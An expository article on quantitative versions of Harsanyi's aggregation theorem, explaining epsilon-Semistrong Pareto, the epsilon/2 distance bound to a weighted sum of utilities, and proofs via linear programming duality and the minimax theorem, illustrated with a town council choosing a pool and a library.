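# Quantitative versions of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

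## Harsanyi's theorem and the question of near-unanimity

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, a result in welfare economics and decision theory, concerns a planner who ranks options with uncertain outcomes on behalf of a group. Suppose that the planner and each person in the group rank the options by expected utility, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in the group is. Then the planner's utility equals a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant. Harsanyi (1955) presented the result in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* as part of a case for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best option is the one with the greatest total well-being.

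In this form, the theorem assumes that the planner respects unanimity completely and concludes that the planner's utility is exactly a weighted sum of individual utilities. A quantitative version assumes that the planner only nearly respects unanimity, measures the shortfall, and bounds how far the planner's utility can be from such a sum. Nascimento (2026) proved bounds of this kind in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*.

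### Lotteries and expected utility

A prize is a sure outcome, such as a new library in a town. A lottery assigns each prize a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A prize counts as the lottery that gives it probability one. Mixing two lotteries x and y in the proportions λ and 1 − λ, with λ between 0 and 1, gives another lottery, λx + (1 − λ)y. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide between two raffle tickets is a mixture with λ = ½. The set of lotteries is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

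An expected-utility function is a utility on lotteries that equals the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the prizes. If a lottery gives the prizes z1, ..., zk the probabilities p1, ..., pk, its utility is p1u(z1) + ... + pku(zk). Such a function preserves mixtures:

u(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λu(x) + (1 − λ)u(y).

Mathematicians call a function with this property affine. The proofs require only that the functions are affine and the set of options is convex, so the theorem applies well beyond lotteries over a finite list of prizes.

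Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when an expected-utility function can represent a person's preferences. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) uses a version of their result with four axioms. Completeness and transitivity make the preferences a consistent ranking. Continuity rules out any prize so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it would outweigh the other prizes. Independence requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third.

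Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also show how to assign the utilities. Take someone who likes bananas best and coconuts least, and set the utilities of these two fruits at 1 and 0. The utility of a strawberry is then the probability s that makes a sure strawberry as good as a lottery giving a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. Define the utility a of an apple in the same way. An even chance of a strawberry or an apple is as good as an even chance of the two matching banana-coconut lotteries, which gives a banana with probability ½s + ½a. So the utility of an even chance of a strawberry or an apple is the average of the two fruits' utilities, as the definition requires.

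The choice of bananas and coconuts as end points is arbitrary. A different choice changes every utility from u to αu + β, where α is positive, much as a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit alters both the size of a degree and the zero point. Mongin and Pivato (2016) point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that these are the only changes that keep the expected-utility form. Cubing a positive utility function preserves the ranking of lotteries, but a lottery's cubed utility is no longer the expected value of its prizes' cubed utilities. Multiplying a person's utility by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves a weighted sum unchanged, so a weight has no meaning until someone has fixed the scale of the utility it multiplies.

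### Three forms of unanimity and the weights they give

Let u1, ..., uN be expected-utility functions for N individuals and u0 one for the planner. A weighted sum is a function

w = a1u1 + ... + aNuN + b,

where the numbers ai are the weights and b is a constant. Economists usually work with three conditions of respect for unanimity, all named after Vilfredo Pareto. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, proved an exact theorem for each.

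| Condition | Requirement for all lotteries x and y | The planner's utility is a weighted sum with |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto Indifference | If every individual is indifferent between x and y, so is the planner | weights of any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | If every individual finds x at least as good as y, so does the planner | weights that are zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto | Semistrong Pareto holds, and the planner strictly prefers x if some individual does | weights that can all be positive |

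In every row, the condition holds if and only if such weights exist. Simple algebra shows that the weights imply the condition. When u0 is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, the constant cancels in any comparison, so u0(x) − u0(y) is the sum of the terms ai[ui(x) − ui(y)]. If every individual difference is zero, so is the planner's. If the individual differences and the weights are all nonnegative, the planner's difference is nonnegative too. It is strictly positive if all weights are also positive and at least one person strictly gains.

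Pareto Indifference alone does not require the planner to be benevolent. A malevolent planner whose utility is minus the sum of everyone else's satisfies it, with a weight of −1 on each person. But without Pareto Indifference, the strict clause of Strong Pareto does not guarantee that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, as an example of De Meyer and Mongin's shows. In it, the options are points (s, t) in a plane, with u1 = t, u2 = −t and u0 = s. The two individuals have exactly opposed preferences, so any option that is better for one is worse for the other, and the strict clause never applies. A planner who had to obey only that clause could therefore care about s alone, which matters to neither individual, and u0 would not be a weighted sum of u1 and u2.

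In the last row, "can all be positive" means that at least one valid list of weights has only positive entries. Suppose again that u2 = −u1, but that the planner's utility is now u1. Any two weights with a1 − a2 = 1 produce this function, such as 1 and 0, 0 and −1, or 2 and 1. Strong Pareto holds, and the weights 2 and 1 are both positive, although many other valid pairs include a zero or a negative number. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, believed that interlocking utilities could leave a planner without any all-positive list, but De Meyer and Mongin's theorem rules that out.

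### Why the theorem holds

A small example illustrates the main idea. A town council, acting as planner, can build a swimming pool, a library, both or neither. One resident, a swimmer, has utility 1 if the town gets a pool and 0 otherwise. Another, a reader, has utility 1 if the town gets a library and 0 otherwise. The council's own utility is 0 for building neither, 0.6 for the pool alone and 0.3 for the library alone. Its utility for building both is not yet specified.

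An either-or coin toss decides between the pool alone and the library alone, while an all-or-nothing toss decides between both buildings and neither. Either toss gives each resident an even chance of getting the building they want, so each is indifferent between the tosses, and by Pareto Indifference the council must be too. The either-or toss is worth ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.45 to the council. The all-or-nothing toss is worth half the utility of building both, so that utility must be 0.9, the sum of 0.6 and 0.3. Hence u0 = 0.6u1 + 0.3u2, where u1 is the swimmer's utility and u2 is the reader's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's elementary proof uses the same kind of comparison, between a lottery in which two people win or lose together and one in which exactly one of them wins.

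Coulhon and Mongin's general proof is geometric. The utility profile of a lottery x is the list U(x) = (u1(x), ..., uN(x)) of the utilities it gives to the N individuals, which is a point in N-dimensional space. In the council's case, the profiles of the four prizes are the corners of a square, and both coin tosses have their profile at its centre.

The set K of all utility profiles is convex because each individual utility preserves mixtures, so the profile of λx + (1 − λ)y is λU(x) + (1 − λ)U(y).

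By Pareto Indifference, two lotteries with the same profile have the same utility for the planner. There is therefore a function F on K with u0(x) = F(U(x)) for every lottery x.

This F preserves mixtures too. Take two profiles P = U(x) and Q = U(y). Then

F(λP + (1 − λ)Q) = u0(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λu0(x) + (1 − λ)u0(y) = λF(P) + (1 − λ)F(Q).

It remains to show that an affine function on a convex set of points is a weighted sum of their coordinates plus a constant. Coulhon and Mongin pick a point in the interior of K, relative to the smallest flat space that contains K. They shift the coordinates and F so that this point is the origin and F is zero there. Since the shifted function preserves mixtures, going half as far from the origin halves its value, and the same proportionality extends it from K to a linear function on the whole flat space. A projection then extends it to all N dimensions.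 A linear function of N coordinates has the form a1p1 + ... + aNpN, and undoing the shift adds the constant b. Over the council's square, the graph of F is a plane that rises by 0.6 along the swimmer's axis and by 0.3 along the reader's.

The sign of a person's weight is easy to find when some pair of lotteries differs in utility for that person alone. If the person gains, a planner who obeys Semistrong Pareto cannot lose, so the weight is not negative. Under Strong Pareto the planner must gain, so the weight is positive. Such pairs need not exist, and De Meyer and Mongin's argument does not require them. For each pair of lotteries, they form a vector from the planner's utility difference and the N individual differences, and they consider the linear space that these vectors span. Under Semistrong Pareto, this space contains no point at which the planner loses while no individual does. A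 hyperplane can therefore separate the space from the region of all such points, and its equation expresses the planner's difference as a weighted sum of the individual ones. Because that region includes arbitrarily large gains for every individual, none of the weights can be negative.

Harsanyi's own proof had a gap, though later repairs left the theorem unchanged. He tacitly assumed that for each individual there is a pair of lotteries between which only that individual is not indifferent, an assumption later called Independent Prospects. According to d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Domotor in 1979 and Border in 1981 showed that the theorem does not need it. In 1984 Fishburn gave a very general proof by a long induction and also derived nonnegative weights from Semistrong Pareto. Border (1985), in *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian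 Cardinal Welfare Theorem*, gave a short proof using a separating hyperplane. Coulhon and Mongin gave another argument in 1989 and also found a technical slip in the version Harsanyi printed in his 1977 book.

### What the exact theorem leaves open

Independent Prospects is unnecessary for the existence of weights, but it decides whether they are unique. For given utility functions, only one list of weights and one constant will do exactly when u1, ..., uN and the constant function are linearly independent, which means that nobody's utility is itself a weighted sum of the other people's. Coulhon and Mongin proved that this algebraic condition and Independent Prospects amount to the same thing. (In Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, the weights are unique only up to a common factor, because there the scale of the planner's utility is free as well.)

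The weights are not unique if two people have identical tastes, because weight can move from one to the other without changing the sum. They are also not unique if there are too few prizes. With M prizes, a utility function is a list of M numbers, and at most M such lists, including the constant one, can be linearly independent. Unique weights therefore require more prizes than people. The council has four prizes and two residents, and only the weights 0.6 and 0.3 fit. If a country of millions chooses among a dozen policies, many lists of weights will always fit the planner's utility function.

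The theorem also concerns one fixed set of preferences, called a "single profile" in social choice theory. If the swimmer takes up reading, the theorem supplies weights for the new preferences but does not relate them to the old weights. Amartya Sen objected on this ground to using the theorem as an axiomatic basis for utilitarianism, which settles the weights in advance and usually makes them equal. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, agreed with him and proved a version in which preferences vary while the weights stay fixed. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from Harsanyi's weighted sum and add axioms that give everyone equal weight once each person's utility is scaled to run from 0 to 1. Near-unanimity is already a question for a single profile, with u0, u1, ..., uN all given, and Nascimento studies it in that setting.

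### When unanimity nearly holds

A small change in the planner's utility can break exact unanimity. In the council example, the utility of building both must be exactly 0.9, so even 0.89 or 0.91 would violate it. With M prizes, the planner's utility is a point in an M-dimensional space. The weighted sums of N individual utilities, plus a constant, form a subspace of at most N + 1 dimensions. So when M is larger than N + 1, almost every expected-utility function a planner might have violates Pareto Indifference.

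Planners also have ordinary reasons to fall short of exact unanimity. Nascimento mentions a planner who does not enforce unanimity in every comparison and accepts options that are close to the best, and adds that economic models only approximate behaviour. The council might also depart from unanimity on principle. If it wants the two residents to win or lose together, it may set the utility of building both at 1. It then values the all-or-nothing toss at 0.5 and the either-or toss at 0.45, although both residents are indifferent between them. Unanimity fails by 0.05, and a weighted sum of the residents' utilities can no longer match the council's utility.

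The function 0.65u1 + 0.35u2 − 0.025 comes close, however. It equals 0.625 for the pool, 0.325 for the library, 0.975 for both and −0.025 for neither. Each of these values differs from the council's utility by 0.025, so the difference at any lottery is at most 0.025.

The exact theorem does not guarantee that such a fit always exists. Its geometric proof fails at the second step if two lotteries with the same utility profile differ even slightly in their utility for the planner, because there is then no function F to extend. Such a small difference might in principle have a large effect, just as slightly tilting one of two nearly parallel lines can move their crossing point far away. The weights can be this sensitive when two people's utilities almost coincide, since a tiny change in the planner's utility may then require a huge change in the weights on them. Because the weights may not even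 be unique, it makes more sense to measure the gap between the utility functions themselves.

The mathematician Stanisław Ulam raised the general form of this question in 1940. He asked whether a map between groups that approximately respects the group operation must be close to a homomorphism, a map that respects it exactly. *Hyers-Ulam-Rassias stability* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics extends the question to any mathematical object that satisfies a property approximately. Rassias, in *On the Ulam Problem for Euler Quadratic Mappings*, quotes Ulam asking, more broadly still, whether a theorem's conclusion remains at least approximately true when its hypotheses change slightly. Donald Hyers gave the first answer in 1941, for the equation f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). He showed that if the two sides never differ by more than ε, some exact solution is within ε of f everywhere.

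Economists have asked the same question about other exact theorems. Nascimento cites Elchanan Mossel's 2012 quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem and work on how far a group's beliefs can depart from a common prior. Nascimento's answer for Harsanyi's theorem has the same form as Hyers's. If unanimity fails by at most ε, the distance to a weighted sum is at most ε/2.

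## Choosing a unit and stating how far unanimity may fail

Nascimento states near-unanimity as a condition called ε-Semistrong Pareto. It requires, for all lotteries x and y:

if ui(x) ≥ ui(y) for every individual i, then u0(x) ≥ u0(y) − ε.

When ε is zero, this condition is Semistrong Pareto. When ε is positive, the planner may prefer y even though everyone else finds x at least as good, but the planner's utility for y may exceed that for x by at most ε.

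The smallest ε for which the council that values both buildings at 1 meets the condition is 0.05. It cannot be smaller because unanimity fails by 0.05 between the two coin tosses. It need not be larger because the council's utility is always within 0.025 of the weighted sum 0.65u1 + 0.35u2 − 0.025, and this sum is never lower for x than for y when both residents find x at least as good as y. The council's utility can therefore favour y over x by at most 0.05.

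Nascimento's condition adapts the idea of ε-optimality from game theory. An option is ε-optimal in a set if no other option in the set is better by more than ε. Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, studied firms that compete over a finite number of periods and settle for strategies close to their best responses to one another. The condition requires that if x is optimal for every individual when the only options are x and y, it is ε-optimal for the planner.

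The condition limits the size of violations, not their number, because one violation produces infinitely many others and a count would mean little. If the planner violates unanimity over x and y by 0.05, mixing each half and half with the same third lottery gives a new pair with a violation of 0.025. Other proportions give violations of every size between 0 and 0.05.

The limit also applies to expected utility, so the planner can lose more than ε once the outcome is known. If the council accepts the either-or toss and gets the library, its utility is 0.3, when the other toss might have given it 1.

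### A unit for ε

The number 0.05 has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale of the planner's utility, u0. Multiplying u0 by 100 doesn't change any of the council's preferences, but it turns a violation of 0.05 into one of 5. Nascimento therefore picks two reference lotteries, H and L, such that the planner strictly prefers H. The unit is the gap u0(H) − u0(L), and the tolerance ε is a fraction of it. A tolerance of 0.05 is then one twentieth of the utility the planner gains by moving from L to H.

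The planner's preferences alone can settle whether a violation stays within this fraction. Mix x with the better reference H, mix y with the worse reference L in the same proportions, and ask whether the planner finds the first mixture at least as good as the second. In symbols, with ≽0 for "at least as good, for the planner, as", the test is

[1/(1 + ε)]x + [ε/(1 + ε)]H ≽0 [1/(1 + ε)]y + [ε/(1 + ε)]L.

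Since u0 preserves mixtures, multiplying both utilities by 1 + ε gives

u0(x) + εu0(H) ≥ u0(y) + εu0(L),

and rearranging gives

u0(y) − u0(x) ≤ ε[u0(H) − u0(L)].

If we scale u0 so that the gap is 1, this is the inequality in ε-Semistrong Pareto. On any other scale, the ε in the definition is the fraction times the gap.

For the council, let H be building both and L building neither, so the gap is 1. Let x be the either-or toss, worth 0.45, and y the all-or-nothing toss, worth 0.5. With ε = 1/20, the weights are 20/21 and 1/21. Mixing x with H gives utility (20 × 0.45 + 1)/21 = 10/21, and mixing y with L gives (20 × 0.5 + 0)/21 = 10/21. The council is indifferent between the two mixtures, so its violation is exactly one twentieth of the unit.

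An interviewer could find this figure without knowing any utilities. The interviewer starts with x and y alone and raises the probability q of the reference lotteries until the council no longer prefers the mixture containing y. The violation is then q/(1 − q) of the unit, which is again 1/20 when q = 1/21. This procedure measures the violation for only one pair, whereas ε-Semistrong Pareto requires every pair that the individuals rank unanimously to pass the test.

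Nascimento also gives a version that uses only even chances. Let H and L be the planner's best and worst options, and choose lotteries x^* and x_* so that the utility of the first exceeds that of the second by ε times the utility gap between H and L. The test is whether an even chance of x^* or x is at least as good as an even chance of x_* or y. For the council, x^* could be a 5% chance of both buildings and otherwise neither, and x_* could be neither for certain. Each side of the comparison is then worth 0.25. In this form, the tolerance is a pair of lotteries that the planner can inspect, and the mixing proportions never change.

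If the prizes are amounts of money, one can state the tolerance in money too. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that the planner finds as good as the lottery. A tolerance of $100 would let the certainty equivalent of x fall at most $100 below that of y. But for a risk-averse planner, $100 adds more utility to a small sum than to a large one. A fixed amount of money therefore permits larger utility losses when the sums are small, so it does not correspond to a single ε.

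### Rescaling and the range of ε

The individuals' scales have no effect on ε. The condition uses their utilities only to establish whether everyone finds x at least as good as y, and changing the scales does not affect that. As in the exact theorem, the weights change to compensate. If αiui + βi replaces ui, with αi positive, then ai/αi replaces ai and the constant b changes to offset the shift in zero point. The weighted sum and its distance from the planner's utility stay the same. The common practice of scaling everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1 is therefore harmless here.

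Multiplying the planner's utility u0 by a positive number α0 multiplies ε, every weight and the distance by α0. On a scale from 0 to 100, the council has a violation of 5, weights of 65 and 35, and a distance of 2.5. Adding a constant to u0 changes only b.

An analyst should therefore report ε divided by the oscillation of u0. The oscillation of a function is its highest value minus its lowest, or the gap between the limits it approaches if it has no highest or lowest value. For lotteries over finitely many prizes, it is the utility of the planner's best prize minus that of the worst, because a lottery's expected utility can't lie outside the range of its prizes' utilities. Dividing by the oscillation is the same as choosing the best and worst prizes as H and L, and it gives the council a ratio of 5% on every scale.

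If the ratio is 1 or more, every planner satisfies ε-Semistrong Pareto, whatever the individuals want, because no two lotteries differ in the planner's utility by more than the oscillation. A ratio of 1 therefore allows even a malevolent planner whose utility is minus the sum of everyone else's. In the town with the pool and the library, this planner has utility 0 for building neither and −2 for building both. Both residents prefer building both to building neither, so the violation is 2, which is the planner's entire oscillation.

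The ratio depends on the list of prizes as well as on the planner's attitude to unanimity. Suppose someone adds a disaster with a utility of −9 to the council's options without creating a larger violation. The oscillation rises from 1 to 10 and the ratio falls from 5% to 0.5%, although the council treats the original options as before. A reported ratio should therefore come with the prizes that set the range of the planner's utility. If infinitely many prizes make that utility unbounded, the oscillation is infinite and the ratio is useless, but a pair of reference lotteries still supplies a unit.

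### Distance and the factor of one half

The distance between two utility functions is the largest absolute difference between them over all lotteries, or the supremum norm of their difference. Nascimento's Proposition 1 relates this distance to oscillation.

Take any list of weights and subtract the weighted utilities from the planner's, leaving out the constant for now:

e(x) = u0(x) − a1u1(x) − ... − aNuN(x).

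By the proposition, the oscillation of e is at most ε if and only if there is a constant b such that a1u1 + ... + aNuN + b is within ε/2 of u0.

To prove the first direction, let M be the supremum of e and m its infimum, and let b = (M + m)/2. The residual e − b then lies between −(M − m)/2 and (M − m)/2, so its absolute value is at most half the oscillation. For the converse, suppose that the residual always lies between −ε/2 and ε/2. Then any two of its values differ by at most ε, and the same is true of e, because adding the constant b does not change the differences.

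No constant improves on the midpoint, because every number is at least (M − m)/2 away from M or from m.

With the weights 0.65 and 0.35, the council's e is 0 when neither or both are built, and −0.05 when only the pool or only the library is built. Its oscillation is 0.05 and its midpoint is −0.025, which is the constant in the weighted sum given earlier. Checking the four prizes is enough because e preserves mixtures and so takes its extreme values at prizes.

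The factor of one half in the bound comes from this centring. A violation is measured across two lotteries and distance at one, so adjusting the constant can split a mismatch of 0.05 between two lotteries into an error of 0.025 at each.

The proposition also shows how a nontrivial ε constrains the weights. If all the weights are zero, e equals u0, and the constant closest to u0 is half the oscillation of u0 away from it. So when ε is smaller than that oscillation, any weighted sum that is within ε/2 of the planner's utility, up to a constant, must give somebody a nonzero weight.

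The argument works for weights of any sign, since centring changes only b. It does not show that suitable weights exist, which requires near-unanimity and Nascimento's main theorem.

### Whether ε measures strength of preference

If differences in expected utility measure strength of preference, ε can naturally be read as a limit on how strongly the planner may prefer y to an option that everyone else finds at least as good. Nascimento mentions this reading but warns that the assumption makes it controversial.

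An example with money from Mongin and Pivato brings out the difficulty. Suppose someone prefers a sure $500 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Then u(500) > ½u(1000) + ½u(0), which rearranges to

u(500) − u(0) > u(1000) − u(500).

The rearranged inequality carries exactly the same information as the original preference, which was about a gamble, so it does not by itself show that the first $500 matters more to this person than the second. If the three utilities are 0, 0.6 and 1, cubing the utility of every lottery preserves the ranking of lotteries but changes these three values to 0, 0.216 and 1, which makes the second $500 appear to matter more. The ranking alone does not determine which set of differences, if either, measures strength of preference.

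Amartya Sen used this point against Harsanyi's claim to have justified utilitarianism. Sen argued that expected utilities help to predict choices under risk, but that we don't have to use them every time we discuss welfare. John Weymark went further in 1991 and called the use of such representations "arbitrary", in a passage that *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes.

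Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by suggesting that the word "well-being" had no settled numerical scale before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was free to adopt the expected-utility scale. Similarly, ordinary talk about size does not determine whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" has twice the width or twice the volume. Rival scales for well-being are hard to construct. One counts the distinct levels of happiness between two states, which requires that happiness is all that matters and that it comes in finitely many steps. Greaves writes about well-being, but the defence also applies to strength of preference if that phrase lacks a settled scale too.

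Other authors add assumptions that link utility for risky choices to strength of preference. *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* gives conditions under which the first measures the second. One condition concerns four acts whose results depend on the state of the world. If the preference difference between the first two acts equals that between the last two in every state, the differences must also be equal overall. Fleurbaey and Mongin discuss a more direct axiom, under which an even chance of x or y is at least as good as an even chance of z or w exactly when the preference for x over z is at least as strong as that for w over y. They object that this axiom comes too close to assuming its conclusion.

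Their own argument begins with a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by adding up individual utilities, with no reference to risk. They assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that obeys expected utility and respects unanimity. Under some conditions on continuity and on the diversity of preferences, the utilities in the original sum must then be expected-utility functions. A critic can still reject the extension to lotteries, on which the argument mostly depends.

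Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, granted that John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected-utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it gave a compelling normative reason to treat the size of utility differences as meaningful. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They accept that the expected-utility axioms do not make utility differences a measure of intensity, but point out that the differences may still measure it, so a critic who denies this needs a separate argument.

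ε-Semistrong Pareto keeps a definite meaning whichever side is right. It depends on the individuals only through their rankings of lotteries, and the reference-lottery test depends only on the planner's ranking. Even if strength of preference is a myth, the council's ε of 0.05 still describes a trade-off under risk. A 1/21 chance of getting both buildings instead of neither exactly makes up for a 20/21 chance of facing the either-or toss instead of the all-or-nothing one. The proof of Proposition 1 is plain arithmetic and needs no interpretation of utility at all.

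Violations of equal size would no longer count as equally mild. Suppose that v measures the planner's strength of preference on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the planner is cautious about risk, with u0 = √v. With ε = 0.1, the planner may reject an option with v = 0.81 that everyone else prefers, in favour of one with v = 1, a difference in strength of 0.19. At the bottom of the scale, the same ε allows a difference of only 0.01, from v = 0 to v = 0.01.

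## The bound with nonnegative weights and its proof

The bound of ε/2 is one half of an equivalence, which Nascimento states as Theorem 3. Let u0, u1, ..., uN be expected-utility functions on any convex set of options. Then ε-Semistrong Pareto holds if and only if some weighted sum

w = a1u1 + ... + aNuN + b, with every ai zero or positive,

is within ε/2 of the planner's utility at every lottery. When ε is zero, the two functions coincide, and the result is the exact theorem for Semistrong Pareto. The theorem allows infinitely many prizes and unbounded utilities, but the number of individuals must be finite.

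One direction takes two lines. Suppose that w is within ε/2 of u0 and that everyone finds x at least as good as y. No weight is negative, so w(x) ≥ w(y), and therefore

u0(x) − u0(y) ≥ [u0(x) − w(x)] − [u0(y) − w(y)] ≥ −ε/2 − ε/2 = −ε.

The other direction is harder because the weights must be derived from a condition that contains none. For the exact theorem, De Meyer and Mongin found them by separating a linear space of utility differences from a region of forbidden points. They could use a whole linear space because exact unanimity does not depend on scale, as any multiple of a zero violation is still zero. But a violation of 0.05 multiplied by a thousand is 50, which may be far above ε. Nascimento points out that this simplification is unavailable when ε is positive, and uses a different method.

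### A proof for finitely many prizes

When there are finitely many prizes, linear programming is enough. Write ui(k) for individual i's utility of prize k, and for any list of weights let

e = u0 − a1u1 − ... − aNuN.

By Proposition 1, the best constant b leaves a distance of half the oscillation of e. The task is therefore to choose nonnegative weights that make this oscillation as small as possible:

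minimise M − m

subject to m ≤ u0(k) − a1u1(k) − ... − aNuN(k) ≤ M for every prize k,

and ai ≥ 0 for every individual i.

The unknowns are the weights and the numbers M and m. At a solution, M is the highest value of e and m is the lowest. The problem is a linear programme, meaning the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns.

Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme that looks for the best lower bound on the minimum of the first. To construct a lower bound, multiply the constraints by nonnegative numbers and add them up. Let yk multiply the constraint e(k) ≤ M, and let xk multiply the constraint m ≤ e(k). The result is a bound on M − m only if the numbers yk add up to one and the numbers xk do too. The multipliers are then probabilities, and they form two lotteries, y and x. Since e preserves mixtures, the sums are e(y) ≤ M and m ≤ e(x). Subtracting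 gives

M − m ≥ e(y) − e(x) = u0(y) − u0(x) + a1[u1(x) − u1(y)] + ... + aN[uN(x) − uN(y)].

The right-hand side still contains the unknown weights. If some individual prefers y to x, a large weight on that person makes it as low as one likes, and the inequality gives no fixed bound. If instead ui(x) ≥ ui(y) for every i, all the terms with weights are nonnegative, and so

M − m ≥ u0(y) − u0(x).

Each lower bound therefore equals the planner's violation at a pair of lotteries x and y, where everyone finds x at least as good as y. The best lower bound is the largest such violation. It is never negative, because x and y may be the same lottery, which gives a violation of zero.

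According to the duality theorem of linear programming, the best lower bound equals the minimum whenever a minimum exists. One exists here, because zero weights satisfy the constraints when M and m are the planner's highest and lowest utilities, and because M − m cannot fall below zero. The smallest possible oscillation of e is thus equal to the largest violation, and

distance from u0 to the nearest weighted sum = ½ × largest violation.

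Under ε-Semistrong Pareto, the largest violation is at most ε, so the distance is at most ε/2. This completes the proof for finitely many prizes.

Mandler (2005), in *Harsanyi's utilitarianism via linear programming*, had already used a simple linear programme to give a short proof of the exact theorem, and adjusted it slightly to obtain the signs of the weights under stronger Pareto conditions. Nascimento notes that theorems of the alternative, which are closely related to linear-programming duality, also yield the approximate results when there are finitely many prizes.

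### Where the worst violation occurs

The proof also shows which pairs of lotteries give the largest violation. With the best weights and such a pair x and y, the chain of inequalities above begins and ends with the same number, so every step is an equality. Hence e(y) = M and e(x) = m, so y gives positive probability only to prizes at which the planner's utility exceeds the weighted sum by the most, and x only to those at which it falls short by the most. The terms with weights must also be zero, so every individual with a positive weight is indifferent between x and y.

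For the council that values both buildings at 1, the all-or-nothing toss is y and the either-or toss is x. Both residents have positive weights and are indifferent between the tosses. The violation of 0.05 matches the oscillation of e at the weights 0.65 and 0.35. This match alone proves that no other pair has a larger violation and no other weights give a closer fit.

Anyone who strictly prefers x in the worst case must have weight zero. So whenever all the best weights are positive, everyone is indifferent in the worst case and the planner is not, which is a breach of Pareto Indifference. For the malevolent planner, x is building both and y is building neither. Both residents strictly prefer x, so both weights are zero, and the nearest weighted sum is the constant −1, which does not depend on what the residents want. The distance is 1, half the violation of 2.

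### Compact sets and the minimax theorem

With infinitely many prizes, the linear programme has infinitely many constraints, so the duality theorem for finite programmes does not apply. Nascimento instead uses the minimax theorem, first under the extra assumptions that the utilities are continuous and the set of options is compact. Roughly, a compact set is bounded and includes its own edges, so a continuous function on it always has a highest and a lowest value. For example, the lotteries over sums between $0 and $1,000 form such a set if money has continuous utility.

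The proof again concerns the quantity e(y) − e(x). Written out as a function of the two lotteries and the list of weights a = (a1, ..., aN), it is

η(x, y, a) = u0(y) − u0(x) + a1[u1(x) − u1(y)] + ... + aN[uN(x) − uN(y)].

Imagine a game in which one player chooses the weights and pays this amount to an opponent, who chooses x and y.

If the first player chooses the weights before the opponent moves, the opponent chooses a y that maximizes e and an x that minimizes it, and receives the oscillation of e. The first player should therefore choose the weights that minimize this oscillation.

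Suppose the opponent chooses the lotteries x and y first. If some individual prefers y to x, the player with the weights can make the payment arbitrarily low by giving that individual a large enough weight. The opponent therefore has to choose a pair for which everyone finds x at least as good as y. Zero weights are then a best reply, and the payment is u0(y) − u0(x), so the most the opponent can secure is the largest violation.

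The minimax theorem gives conditions under which the order of moves makes no difference. Applied to this game, it equates the smallest oscillation with the largest violation, as linear programming did for finitely many prizes. John von Neumann proved the original theorem in 1928 for finite-dimensional simplices, the shapes that lotteries over finitely many prizes form. Here the weights can be arbitrarily large, so their set is not compact. The set of pairs (x, y) is compact, however, and *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) gives a version, due to Hellmuth Kneser and Ky Fan, that requires only one of the two sets to be compact. Sion also observes that, for functions of this kind, compactness and continuity are used only to reduce the problem to finite-dimensional simplices.

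### Why the weights stay bounded

The minimax theorem shows that the oscillation can come arbitrarily close to the largest violation, but getting closer might require weights that grow without bound. Nascimento uses the fact that the society is finite to prove that some list of weights reaches the limit.

Weights can be larger than necessary. If two people have opposed utilities, u2 = −u1, the weights 101 and 100 give the same weighted sum as 1 and 0. The first step is to remove this excess. A group of people is independent if a weighted sum of their utilities is constant only when all its weights are zero. If the people with positive weights are not independent, there are numbers ci for them, not all zero, that make the sum of the ciui constant, and we can choose the signs so that at least one ci is positive. We then replace each weight ai with ai − tci, increasing t from zero until a weight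 reaches zero. This changes the weighted sum only by a constant, makes no weight negative, and leaves fewer people with positive weights. Repeating this step leads to an independent group. The general result is Carathéodory's theorem for cones.

We take a sequence of weight lists whose oscillations approach the smallest possible value, and trim each list in this way. A society of N people has at most 2^N − 1 independent groups, so at least one group appears infinitely often in the sequence. We keep only the lists that belong to that group.

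Suppose that the weights in these lists grew without bound. Divide each list by its largest weight, and divide the corresponding η by the same number. The planner's term, u0(y) − u0(x), shrinks to zero. Since η never exceeds the oscillation of e, and these oscillations approach a finite number, the upper limit on η shrinks to zero as well. Some subsequence of the rescaled lists then converges to a list c whose largest entry is 1 and for which

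the sum of the terms ci[ui(x) − ui(y)] is at most 0 for all x and y.

Swapping x and y reverses the sign of this sum, so it must be zero for every pair. The sum of the c_i u_i is then constant, which contradicts the independence of the group. The weights therefore stay bounded. A subsequence converges, and by continuity its limit attains the smallest oscillation.

This gives Theorem 1, which states that the smallest oscillation equals the largest violation for compact sets and continuous utilities. Nascimento describes it as essentially an aggregation result without the Pareto axioms, because it applies to any planner, however far from unanimity. Theorem 2 adds the assumption that the largest violation is at most ε, in which case the distance is at most ε/2.

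### Removing compactness and continuity

Many natural sets of options are not compact. For instance, if the prizes are sums of money with no upper limit, a planner's utility may have no highest value. Theorem 3 covers these cases by building up from finite sets.

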